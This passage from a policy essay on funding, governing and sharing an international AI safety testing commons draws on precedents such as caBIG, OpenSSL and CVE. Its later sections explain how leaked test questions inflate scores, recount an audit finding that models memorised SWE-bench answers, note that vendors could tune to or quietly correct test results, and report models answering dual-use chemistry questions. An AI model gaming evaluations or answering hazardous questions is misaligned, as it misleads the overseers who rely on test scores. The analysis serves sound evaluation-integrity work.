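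James Love, who runs the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell the resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, replies that by then the company can refuse to sign. She is probably right about companies that can sell everything they make in rich countries. Love's plan is more likely to work if countries with large markets also require the contract.

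Meanwhile the United States, which has left WHO, is making its own deals. Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, compiled the provisions on sharing specimens and data from US agreements with several African countries. KBIA quotes Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, who compares such deals to termites in a house that is still being built. If a country has already promised its samples to one government in return for health aid, it has less to offer a common system.

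A safety commons could run into a milder version of this problem. For example, a company could use the Swahili tests in the African benchmark to improve a product that most Swahili speakers can't afford. The people who wrote the tests have less bargaining power than Indonesia had, because a company can hire other Swahili speakers but can't get a new virus from a country without an outbreak. Still, people may not contribute again if they got nothing the first time. A commons could offer them something fairly cheap in return, such as the results whenever someone runs a model on their questions.

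### caBIG, the free software that few centres used

The National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of cancer research, launched the Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid (caBIG) in 2004 to let researchers, doctors and patients across the country share data and software. Its principles closely resemble those of the New Delhi framework. The tools were free and open source, anyone could help develop them, and each institution kept control of its own data. By 2011 there were more than 70 tools.

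That March, a group of scientists convened by the institute's advisory board, including the head of the centre that houses GenBank, reported on the programme. Their report, the National Cancer Institute's *An Assessment of the Impact of the NCI Cancer Biomedical Informatics Grid* (2011), drew on interviews with 59 people at 46 institutions and found that caBIG had cost at least $350 million in seven years. caBIG officials had recently put the cost at $200 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *How NCI's Plans for Software Giveaway Sank In Scientific and Legal Disputes* (2011). Even allowing for differences in accounting, caBIG spent around thirty times as much each year as TREC.

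Few cancer centres used the most ambitious parts of caBIG. Of the 51 centres that had caBIG tools, only 7 regularly ran its infrastructure software, and 21 had no plans to. This software included caGRID, which cost at least $8.9 million and was meant to connect everyone's data. The University of Chicago helped build caGRID but didn't use it. The clinical trial management tools cost at least $50 million. One of the programme's tables showed 8 centres using them regularly, although another gave a higher figure. Between 60% and 70% of centres used one of two commercial products instead.

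Users described the tools as complicated, unreliable and hard to adapt. Even a good free tool would have been expensive to adopt, because a hospital has to train its nurses and data managers and connect the software to its existing records. The reviewers wrote that licence fees are small compared with these costs. The ministry would be in the same position if it received Inspect but had no one to connect the tool to the vendor's chatbot.

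Staff from caBIG visited 49 cancer centres in 2003 and 2004 to ask what people needed, and the most common requests were for help with clinical data. But the programme then tried to cover almost every area of cancer research. The contractors who steered much of the work understood technology better than cancer research. Managing the contracts took 25–30% of the budget.

Several parts of caBIG succeeded. Shared vocabularies for cancer data spread into software at nearly every cancer centre, including commercial products. GenePattern, a tool for analysing genes, was popular, but the Broad Institute in Massachusetts had already established it before caBIG paid $1.8 million to make it compatible. caTissue, for tracking tissue samples, spread because few commercial alternatives existed. caArray, for storing gene data, cost $9.3 million but had about a dozen serious users at the smaller centres,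 because good free and commercial alternatives already existed.

These differences are stronger evidence than a comparison of caBIG with TREC, because the same institute funded all the tools in the same years for mostly the same users. Most of the tools that spread either met a need that nothing else met or already had users before caBIG. The amount spent on a tool poorly predicted whether anyone would use it.

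The programme reported that almost all the institute's cancer centres used its tools and that caGRID had more than 145 connection points. But the institute also paid for staff at the centres to promote adoption, and some of them spent part of their time on the centre's other computing work. The reviewers thought this might explain why so few centres had complained, since a centre that called the tools useless might have lost the post.

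The reviewers blamed most of the problems on a lack of independent oversight. No outside scientists had reviewed the projects before they started, and caBIG's management committee made the funding decisions itself. The reviewers recommended an immediate halt to most software development, an audit, and a return to shared standards and proven academic tools.

caBIG lasted another year in reduced form. In March 2012 its interim director insisted that it was "continuing to operate", as Proffitt (2012), in *Future Under Review for caBIG and NCI's Informatics Strategy*, reported. Later that year the institute replaced it with a smaller scheme, the National Cancer Informatics Program. So caBIG didn't close because the money suddenly ran out. It had taken on more software than the institute could afford to maintain, and too few people used that software to justify the cost.

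Some specialists thought the verdict was too harsh. In The ASCO Post's *Lessons Learned from caBIG*, Daniel Masys, an expert in medical computing, said "caBIG really works" and pointed especially to its data standards. The review had also praised those standards, so the two sides disagreed more about whether the results justified the cost than about what had worked.

### Comparing the cases

People who want a joint international laboratory often call for a "CERN for AI". CERN's founding treaty came into force in 1954, and annual contributions from its member states, based largely on their national income, have sustained it for seventy years. But its members share a few very large machines that none of them could easily afford alone, and physicists have to use them to get the data. The people running a safety commons have to persuade hundreds of separate organisations to adopt common tools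 when each could carry on without them, which was also caBIG's problem. CERN is therefore a good model for funding a laboratory, but we can learn little from it about how to get a ministry to run a test.

| | TREC | Protein Data Bank and GenBank | Influenza network and GISAID | caBIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people shared** | Documents, questions and relevance judgments | Protein structures and DNA sequences | Virus samples and sequences | Software and data standards |
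| **Why they contributed** | A fair comparison with rivals | Journals and funders required it | Access to vaccines, or credit for data | Grants and contracts |
| **Who paid** | NIST and its partners | Mostly governments | Governments, and vaccine companies since 2011 | The National Cancer Institute |
| **Who checked quality** | Paid assessors | Archive staff, more strictly for proteins | Specialist laboratories and database staff | Mostly the programme itself |
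| **What nearly broke it** | Outdated tests | Too few deposits, and a backlog at GenBank | Indonesia's refusal, and disputes over access | Low use and high upkeep, which did end it |

In the three cases that lasted, contributors got something they wanted in return. Search researchers got a score, biologists got a publication, and governments that shared a virus at least had a claim on the vaccine. caBIG paid centres to take part, but many took the money and made little use of the software. The New Delhi call for tools offered contributors publicity and some influence over the Commons. This may be enough to persuade a university to submit a tool, but probably not to repair it three years later.

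caBIG was open, free and federated, and it had annual meetings, support centres and a large budget, but these evidently weren't enough to make it succeed. The Trusted AI Commons is also open, free and federated, and caBIG's history suggests that these features are weak predictors of whether anyone will use it.

But these cases are not a fair sample. People remember the Protein Data Bank because it survived, and caBIG's failure is well documented only because it was expensive enough for the institute to investigate. Most shared tools that fail probably just stop getting updates. Some are never built. Spärck Jones and a colleague proposed a large shared test collection in 1975 but never found the money for it, though the idea was sound enough for TREC to use seventeen years later. If many failed projects also offered contributors a good return, a good return matters less than the table suggests.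 Projects that survive can also lack secure funding, as happened with the encryption software OpenSSL and the CVE list of software flaws.

The cases also differ from AI testing in who has something to gain from the results. About a third of the organisations in TREC were companies, but NIST (2011) describes the research as "precompetitive", and the organisers told participants not to claim that they were the best at TREC, particularly in their marketing. Participants also ran their own systems and submitted the results. That was reasonable when a false result would mostly have won admiration from colleagues, but it is riskier when a government contract depends on the score. A chatbot vendor could tune its product to the test, or have staff quietly correct the answers before submitting them.

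caBIG came closer to this situation, and handled it badly. It awarded bronze and silver labels to software that met its standards. Commercial companies couldn't get anything above bronze because caBIG had no process for certifying their products at a higher level. Its own tools received silver automatically, without formal certification. The reviewers warned that this made fair competition harder, and some of the contractors who helped to manage the programme were also developing software for it.

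## Who would pay for it, and who would govern it?

caBIG had at least $350 million and one national institute to pay its bills. An international commons has no obvious payer, because each government does better if another one pays.

Suppose a testing tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of 20 countries. Together they would gain $40 million, four times the cost. But a country that built the tool alone would spend $10 million and get back only $2 million, so none of them builds it. If the tool were worth $12 million to a 21st country, perhaps because it has a large AI industry to oversee, that country would build it for a net gain of $2 million, and the other 20 would get $40 million in benefits without paying anything.

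Inspect probably came about roughly this way. The UK AI Security Institute needed software for its own tests and lost little by letting everyone else copy it. Free-riders do no harm in such a case, but they have no say in what the tool does. Suppose the builder could spend another 5 to make the tool work in 20 more languages, which would be worth 1 to each of the other 20 countries and nothing to the builder. The total benefit would be 20, but the builder has no reason to pay for the work, so the social affairs ministry would get an excellent tool that works only in English.

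Without a large country to fund the tool, a smaller group could still pay for it. Six countries that split the cost of 10 would each spend about 1.67 on something worth 2 to them. Each would prefer to let the others pay, but it can promise to pay its share only if the other five pay theirs. A country that then withdraws saves 1.67 but loses a tool worth 2, leaving it 0.33 worse off. The tool exists, although the other fourteen countries still pay nothing. The arrangement can fail if each of the six expects a seventh country to take its place when it leaves.

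Treaties have used conditions like this on a much larger scale. The economist Scott Barrett compared two of them in a 2007 book on global public goods, which Anomaly reviewed in *Why Cooperate?* (2009). Once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put obligations on only 38 rich countries and let more than 150 others benefit without contributing. Anomaly adds that ozone-damaging chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels didn't, so the sanctions may explain only part of the Montreal Protocol's success.

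A safety commons could keep its software open to everyone and reserve its engineers' time for members that pay dues, since it can't restrict trade to make countries pay. The dues would have to rise with national income, or the countries that most need the engineers' help couldn't afford it.

### Best shots, sums and weakest links

The harm from free-riding also depends on whether a good needs one strong effort, many contributions or everyone's participation, a distinction Blomquist and colleagues make. Hirshleifer (1983) compared the three cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Suppose three countries put in efforts of 2, 3 and 7. If the good depends on the sum, everyone gets 12. If only the largest effort counts (a *best-shot* good), everyone gets 7. If the smallest effort sets the level (a *weakest-link* good), everyone gets 2. Barrett's examples include a missile to deflect an asteroid,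 which one country could build for all, and the eradication of polio, which fails if a single country drops out.

Free-riding is worst for best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts. Countries that put in less have wasted their money, so each has a reason to stop once it expects another to do better, and they may all end up waiting. With a weakest-link good, a country that cuts its own effort lowers the result for itself too. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern when they had people play games based on these goods.

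For weakest-link goods, though, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows in a simple model of computer reliability that the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of effort for everyone. The others have no reason to do more. When costs differ, adding parties makes the result worse, because a larger group is more likely to include one with very high costs.

| Part of the commons | How efforts combine | Funding that fits |
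|---|---|---|
| **Test software** | Mostly best-shot | One lead funder, or a small group, with a long commitment |
| **Language coverage** | Mostly a sum | A pooled fund that pays local teams |
| **Incident monitoring** | Partly weakest-link | Help for the countries that are least able to report |

One good piece of test software serves everyone, and a second that does the same job adds little, so asking twenty governments to build one each would be wasteful. It makes more sense for one government to pay for several years of work and for the others to help maintain the software.

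Each contribution adds to language coverage, but a thousand extra questions in Swahili don't make up for a missing set in Akan. Each language's test set is therefore a small good of its own, which few countries would pay for. Varian also found that the party that cares most ends up doing the work, even if another could do it more cheaply. For instance, a British institute worried about Hindi might write the Hindi tests itself, although a team in India would probably write better ones for less. A pooled fund avoids this because the country that pays doesn't have to do the work.

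Monitoring is a weakest-link good, one limited by its weakest contributor, only for some failures. Suppose a fault in a chatbot appears in five countries, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 67%. But if the fault occurs in only one language, spoken in one country, the chance is 20%, and spending elsewhere won't raise it. A rich country that wants early warning of such faults may therefore do better to pay for a reporting office abroad than to enlarge its own.

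### Why upkeep is harder to fund than a launch

Repairs to existing tools are easy to neglect because they attract less notice than a new tool, which a minister can announce. OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic, shows how serious this neglect can become. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from other people's servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that it exposed 24–55% of popular websites that used this kind of encryption. At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had a backlog of almost 1,500 unresolved issues.

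OpenSSL's customers paid for particular things they wanted but, with very few exceptions, not for upkeep such as reviewing old code or managing releases. Steve Marquess, who looked after the project's money, explained this in a post that Zeus News reproduces. The team earned most of its income from contracts at $250 an hour, and it had about $100,000 of signed work that nobody was free to do. In the week after Heartbleed, about two hundred people donated roughly $9,000 in total. Marquess thought the project needed at least six full-time developers.

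Large-scale funding came only after Heartbleed had done its damage. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source software, started a fund that paid for two full-time developers and a security audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled. Developers found 91 security flaws between 2014 and 2016, all but five of them in code written before Heartbleed. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may mean that nobody is looking for them, and the same is probably true of a benchmark with no reported faults.

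Most of the improvements lasted at least until the end of 2019. The number of people who had contributed code rose from 51 before Heartbleed to 554 after it, but about 60% of the newcomers made a single change. In 2025, individuals made 21% of OpenSSL's code changes but did only 2% of the reviews, while the project's own staff did 72%. If a commons relies on voluntary networks, as the New Delhi framework does, volunteers will probably offer new tests more readily than they check old ones.

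OpenSSL now has two sources of income. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reports 21 staff and nearly balanced books, with all its revenue from support contracts. The separate OpenSSL Foundation (2024) says gifts from companies such as Bloomberg and Microsoft helped it hire more people. A safety commons could also sell support, but it would have fewer likely customers. Companies pay for OpenSSL because their products stop working without it, whereas a ministry may test a chatbot only once every few years. AI vendors would have more reason to pay, but the commons would then depend on money from the companies whose products its tools test.

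The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list had a much larger budget than OpenSSL, but it depended on a single funder. The list gives each known software flaw a number, so that a hospital in Canada and a security firm in Japan can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with money from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to end. The website would stay up but no new flaws would be added after 16 April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA then extended the $57.8 million contract by eleven months on the day it expired, as The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports.

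The scare lasted about a day, but it had longer-term effects. Members of the list's board set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to keep the list stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). The EU launched its own database. Backups are sensible, but if several lists number the same flaws differently, users lose the common numbering that was the shared list's main benefit.

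The CVE programme's funding now looks much safer. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract and, citing unnamed sources, that the programme seems to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Governance has improved less, since even the programme's board can't see what the new contract says, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 lawmakers were planning to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE entries. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts were sceptical, partly because the agency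 hadn't released the baseline figures needed to tell whether quality improves.

So users around the world still depend on one government's budget. If only India funded the commons' secretariat, the commons would be in the same position, with far fewer users to protest if the money stopped.

### Where the money could come from

Government institutes have the most money, but they spend it mainly on their own work. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its institute, and in 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its own. Arcadia Impact got £53,000 to maintain Inspect Evals for three months. A full year at that rate would cost about £212,000, so a single institute could easily afford to maintain a shared collection. But each institute answers to its own government, which will ask why the institute should fix other people's tests.

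AI companies could pay instead, but it would then be harder to keep the assessors independent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each would contribute $10–50 million, so five companies might supply $50–250 million a year. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and no assessor could stay with the same company beyond a set period. These rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be checking Enron's books.

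Pooling the money removes the most direct pressure on assessors, since no company can dismiss one who embarrasses it. But a company can leave a voluntary fund, and the fund would be hurt most if its largest contributor left. Because the plan is for assessors of general-purpose models, it also wouldn't pay anyone to write questions about child benefit unless the fund's rules provided for it.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest building on the AI Safety Fund. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and philanthropists started the fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, which made the grants somewhat more independent of the companies.

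Industry grants for benchmarks tend to follow what the industry wants to measure. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that sells training data and test environments to AI developers, has committed $3 million to open benchmarks and received hundreds of applications. The projects it lists measure how well AI agents program, use computers or carry out professional work. These measurements are useful, but none of the projects is mainly about safety or about public services in smaller languages. One grant did pay for the upkeep of a popular test of agents, whose team corrected 28 tasks and began checking the test continuously.

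The Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use, has a larger and steadier income. It opened in May 2026 with $20 million a year from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest and several philanthropists, according to Duffy's *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*. Common Sense Media, the non-profit that set it up, promises that funders will have no say in the institute's operation or research.

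This rule covers interference in a particular study, but a funder who dislikes the results can still decline to pay next year, and the staff know it. Multi-year commitments would help, as would a limit on how much any one company may give. The best evidence of independence will be a funder paying again after its product gets a bad rating.

| Source | Size | What it pays for | Main weakness for a commons |
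|---|---|---|---|
| **National institutes** | £100 million at launch in Britain | Mostly their own staff and tests | National priorities come first |
| **Proposed assessment fund** | $10–50 million from each large company | Outside assessors | Companies can leave |
| **AI Safety Fund** | Just over $10 million at launch | Research grants | Small, with no steady income |
| **Snorkel AI's grants** | $3 million | Open benchmarks | Mostly about capability |
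| **Youth AI Safety Institute** | $20 million a year | Tests and ratings of products for young people | Funders may not renew |

A commons would probably need money from both governments and companies. Government dues could cover the secretariat and a few maintainers, which need funding every year, while company money could go through a pooled fund to particular projects. If a company left, the commons would lose some new tests but could still repair the old ones.

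### Four possible homes

Whoever holds the budget will shape what the commons does. The table gives rough judgements on four possible hosts.

| Host | Speed | Neutrality | Protection from vendors | Voice for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host-state secretariat** | High | Depends on one government | Depends on that government | Good if the host wants it |
| **International organisation** | Low | Fairly high | Fairly good | Formal votes, if they are members |
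| **Software foundation** | High | Fairly high between states | Weak | Weak |
| **Network of institutes** | Medium to high | Medium | Fairly good | Weak for countries without an institute |

The New Delhi plan, a secretariat in one country, can start at once because only one government has to approve the staff, but it has the weakness that CVE exposed. The host can hand over control later, though. ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet addresses, began with a board appointed by an American agency. After the United States decided to give up its role, new rules made the board answer to internet users and other interested groups. India could run the Commons for its first few years and publish a date for a similar handover.

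International organisations move slowly because their members have to agree on staff and money, but no single vendor or government can easily take control of them. The OECD already has a tool catalogue and a secretariat, but most African governments are outside its partnership on AI. They would have more say at the United Nations, where agreement takes even longer.

Software foundations are good at maintaining code. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, had more than 270 active contributors from 112 organisations in 2025 and awarded $663,000 for technical work, according to OpenSSF (2025). But members of such bodies usually gain influence by paying dues and contributing engineers' time, and technology companies have more of both to give than ministries do. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include AI vendors.

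Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue for networks over any central body because AI changes too fast for a single organisation, and a network can carry on when one member fails. They accept that members will duplicate some work, and regard this as a set of natural experiments. This is persuasive for test methods, since nobody yet knows which ones will hold up, but less so for maintaining tools, where one working version is better than four half-funded ones.

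Networks can also leave nobody in charge. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, which also favours a federated network, asks who is responsible for making trust in AI work in practice. It warns that people in a handful of countries build and test most of the influential models, and that many languages get little attention. It proposes regional groups that develop their own expertise and contribute to shared standards, with the Smart Africa AI Council as a starting point. This could suit a ministry that will never have a national institute, if the regional group has paid staff.

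The parts of the commons don't all need the same host, and no host does well on everything. A software foundation could look after the code. An international organisation or a regional body could hold the money for languages and let poorer countries vote on how to spend it, which would also satisfy Ostrom's principle that people who live under the rules should help to change them. The drawback of splitting the work is that a ministry needs one place to call when a test gives an odd result. A small secretariat could take those calls even if it ran nothing else.

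### Can rivals share?

The White House has rejected global AI governance, which rules out American support for a central body with authority over companies. But an American university could still repair a test written in Singapore, and a company in California could still run it.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new body instead, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Such a body might well pay for tools and training that poorer countries need. But a commons based in Shanghai would struggle to recruit the American institutes and companies that have the most experience of testing advanced models. One based in Washington would have the same problem with Chinese institutes and companies, which is an argument for a host outside both countries.

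The United Nations now has two bodies that include both rivals' concerns, but neither builds tools. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, and according to the Atlantic Council, some of the discussion there was about the practical infrastructure that trustworthy AI would need. The panel could become a useful customer for a commons, because it will need comparable test results from many countries and has no laboratory to produce them.

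Governments that distrust each other can still share some technical work. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion, because an accident on either side would have endangered both. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues use this case and others to consider what rivals could share on AI (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They look for four dangers: joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

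They judge verification research and shared protocols to be easier than the rest. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Shared protocols, including a common definition of an AI incident, are easier because countries can write down what they all already know. Infrastructure and evaluations are harder, and these would make up most of a safety commons.

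Even within the harder areas, a commons could share some tools with little risk. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software such as Inspect and Project Moonshot probably reveals nothing sensitive, and that building benchmarks together carries limited risk. Tests for false or biased content are also fairly safe to share, since material like the ministry's questions about child benefit would not help a foreign army.

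Sharing becomes risky with tests of dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks. To measure the most a model can do, testers need techniques that draw out its best performance, and those techniques can also improve a rival's model. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress. These conclusions rest on reasoning about risks rather than on records of what has leaked from past joint work, so governments may reasonably make different choices about what to share. Developing shared code in the open and paying people who find flaws in it would make back doors harder to hide, but this only works for material that everyone is allowed to see.

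## What can be shared without spoiling the tests or spreading dangerous knowledge?

Publishing a test lets other people find its mistakes, translate it and run it on systems its makers never considered. But AI developers gather training data from the public internet, so they can end up training their next model on a published test. A few tests also contain knowledge that could help someone do serious harm.

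### How a leak inflates a score

Suppose a model passes 70% of a test's 1,000 questions. Then 300 of the questions, a representative sample, leak into its training data, and the model now always passes those. It still passes 70% of the other 700, which is 490, so its score rises to 790 out of 1,000, or 79%, although it is no better at answering new questions. If this were the social affairs ministry's benefits chatbot, its apparent error rate would have fallen from 30% to 21%.

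If a model truly passes a share *p* of the questions and a share *L* has leaked, its score is *p* + *L*(1 − *p*). Weaker models gain more because they would otherwise fail more questions. If 30% of the questions leak, a model that truly passes 70% would score 79% and one that truly passes 50% would score 65%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 14. A leak can also reverse a ranking, since the model that scores 79% would beat a rival that truly passes 75% and never saw the leaked questions. Real models don't remember everything they train on, so the effect of a given leak is usually smaller.

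A test becomes less useful as its questions leak, and secrecy only slows the leaks. If each round of testing leaks 5% of the remaining secret questions, 40% will have leaked after ten rounds, and a model that would otherwise score 70% could score 82% by learning the leaked answers. A commons therefore has to fund new questions as well as protect the old ones.

New questions also help detect a leak. If the model scores 79% on the old test but only 70% on 200 new questions of the same difficulty, the 9-point difference is larger than the margin of error of about 7 points. With 100 new questions, the margin is about 9 points, so staff could easily miss the leak.

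### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of how well AI models program, had both leaked questions and faulty marking. It has 500 problems, taken from real faults in 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the fault, and writes a repair, which automatic tests check. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older one and kept the best. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

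To look for leaks, OpenAI had one of its models question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem description. Google's model did so for one problem from its identification number alone. This shows that some of the problems had leaked, but OpenAI didn't report what share of them each model had memorised, so nobody can work out the true scores.

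OpenAI also checked 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the automatic tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because a repair didn't use a name that wasn't in the description. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

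The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems, which OpenAI chose because models struggled with them. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. One OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a detail from the project's release notes. Models that had seen the answers could pass faulty tests, which made the faults harder to notice.

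OpenAI had some stake in this verdict, since it sells models and progress on the benchmark had slowed. But it had also created the benchmark, and its examples included its own model. Anyone can check the faulty problems because they are public.

The audit therefore supports both secrecy and openness. The problems leaked because they were public, but being public also lets outsiders confirm their faults. Three experts reviewed each problem in 2024 and missed those faults. A secret test could have just as many, and far fewer people would be able to find them.

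### Tests that are dangerous to publish

By contrast, DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that appeared in October 2026, was kept as a *held-out test*, one whose items are secret from those being tested. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it with the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they mostly answered it.

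Max Fenkell of Scale said the secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, which happens when models learn tests that circulate widely. But it also means outside chemists can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is right, so they have to trust the company and the experts it used for the 67% figure. FedScoop reports no arrangement for other governments to run the test.

For some tests, leaking dangerous knowledge would be a bigger problem than spoiling the score. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer networks, may contain information useful to an attacker. The marking guide can be more dangerous than the questions because it describes a good answer.

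A commons can publish ordinary test questions once it stops using them, and outsiders can then check whether the old scores were sound. It has to keep hazardous tests secret even after they are out of date, because the knowledge in them remains dangerous. This means only cleared specialists can ever check the scores from those tests.

Test results can be sensitive too. A table that shows which model answers the most dangerous questions would help a buyer avoid that model and help an attacker choose it. One reasonable compromise is to tell the developer immediately and publish the result once the problem is fixed or a deadline passes, so the developer can't delay publication forever.

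A commons that applied the rules for chemical weapons to its whole collection would be safe but almost useless, because very little of what the ministry needs is hazardous.

### Ways to share part of a test

The easiest remedy is to publish the software and keep the real questions private. A commons could give away the code, the marking guidance and a few dozen practice questions, so that others can see how the test works and write their own versions. Someone then has to store the real questions and run them for people who aren't allowed to see them.

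Testing can also expose private questions to the vendor. When a vendor hosts the chatbot on its own computers, it receives every question the ministry asks. A contract can forbid the vendor from keeping the questions or training on them, but the ministry can't easily check that the vendor complies.

Rotating the questions limits the damage. For example, a commons with 1,000 questions could replace 250 every three months and publish the old ones, so no question stayed in use for more than a year. If an expert needs an hour to write and check each question, the replacements would take 1,000 hours a year for each language, which is more than half of a full-time job. OpenAI, which has far more money than any likely commons, calls private authorship "resource-intensive".

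A new set may also be harder or easier than the old one, so scores from different years are hard to compare. The commons can correct for this by running one unchanged model on both sets. If it gets 70% on the old questions and 66% on the new ones, the new set is about four points harder, at least for that model. The commons should use a model it can keep a copy of, because companies change and withdraw the models they host.

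*Tiered access* means rules that open some resources to everyone and restrict others to vetted users. A safety commons would probably need three levels.

| Material | Who gets it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Software, practice questions and retired tests** | Everyone | Developers can train on the questions |
| **Questions in current use** | Testers who sign an agreement, with a log of each use | Fewer people can find mistakes |
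| **Hazardous tests** | A few cleared specialists, while others see some results | Everyone else has to trust the specialists |

Strict access rules deter honest users as well as careless ones. If a ministry needs six months and a lawyer to get the current test questions, it will probably buy the chatbot without using them to test it.

The most ambitious remedy protects both sides. The tester can't copy the model, and the developer can't see the test. It could work like this:

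1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The developer puts an encrypted copy of the model on a computer that neither side controls alone, and the tester adds the encrypted questions.
3. The computer unlocks both only if it is running the agreed program.
4. The program puts the questions to the model and records the replies.
5. The tester receives the replies to mark, the developer receives only the final score, and the computer erases everything else.

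*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities that drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It includes secure infrastructure for outside audits, which would protect companies' intellectual property and prevent theft of their models. It also calls for testers to keep evaluation resources secure and maintained, so that developers can't game them. The paper presents the audit infrastructure as something researchers still have to develop, so a commons shouldn't plan on buying it ready-made.

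Even if it works well technically, a developer would learn that its model had failed but not on which questions. The developer couldn't then repair the fault or show that the test was wrong, and the SWE-bench audit gives good reason to suspect that such tests sometimes are. The tester could reveal a few of the failed questions, but then couldn't use them again.

This arrangement would also rarely suit the ministry. Many small vendors build their chatbots on a larger company's model and don't have a copy to put on a neutral computer. They would need the larger company's help, which the company could refuse unless a law or contract required it.

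### Who does the vetting

Whoever decides which testers may see the private questions has power over the commons. A national institute can check its own citizens, but it may turn away foreigners for political reasons. AI companies know the risks well but shouldn't choose who examines them, because they already have a strong position. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and they face a "lopsided power dynamic" and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. In September 2026, six large companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise was voluntary.

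A commons could do better with a small panel from several countries that publishes its criteria, gives reasons for refusals, and allows appeals to an outside body. GISAID, the virus database, got into trouble partly because suspended scientists could not appeal to one. Checks should also be stricter for more dangerous material. A signed agreement and a secure account are enough for test questions about child benefit, while a test involving dangerous chemistry justifies background checks and a locked room.

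Poorer countries could easily end up with only tests that models may already have seen. Access to private tests usually depends on requirements such as a secure building or a security agency that can vouch for staff, which are hard to meet in a country without an AI safety institute. The African benchmark is public, so developers have been able to train on it since July 2026, while DualChem's questions are still secret. If this pattern continues, only governments with testing centres will have fresh tests.

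A test can still be useful after developers have had the chance to train on it. A vendor that trains on the African tests may well make its product safer in those languages, although the score then provides little evidence about failures the tests don't cover. A buyer can also reasonably reject a model that does badly on questions its developer could have studied in advance. Public tests are therefore better for ruling products out than for showing that one is good enough.

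Countries without an institute could also benefit from a private test without holding it. They could ask a regional centre to run it and send back the score, the margin of error and a description of the main kinds of failure. Local teams that write new questions could publish three in every ten and leave the rest with the centre. This would keep fresh tests in the region only if someone pays the centre's staff, who would otherwise have a long queue and no time to write replacements.

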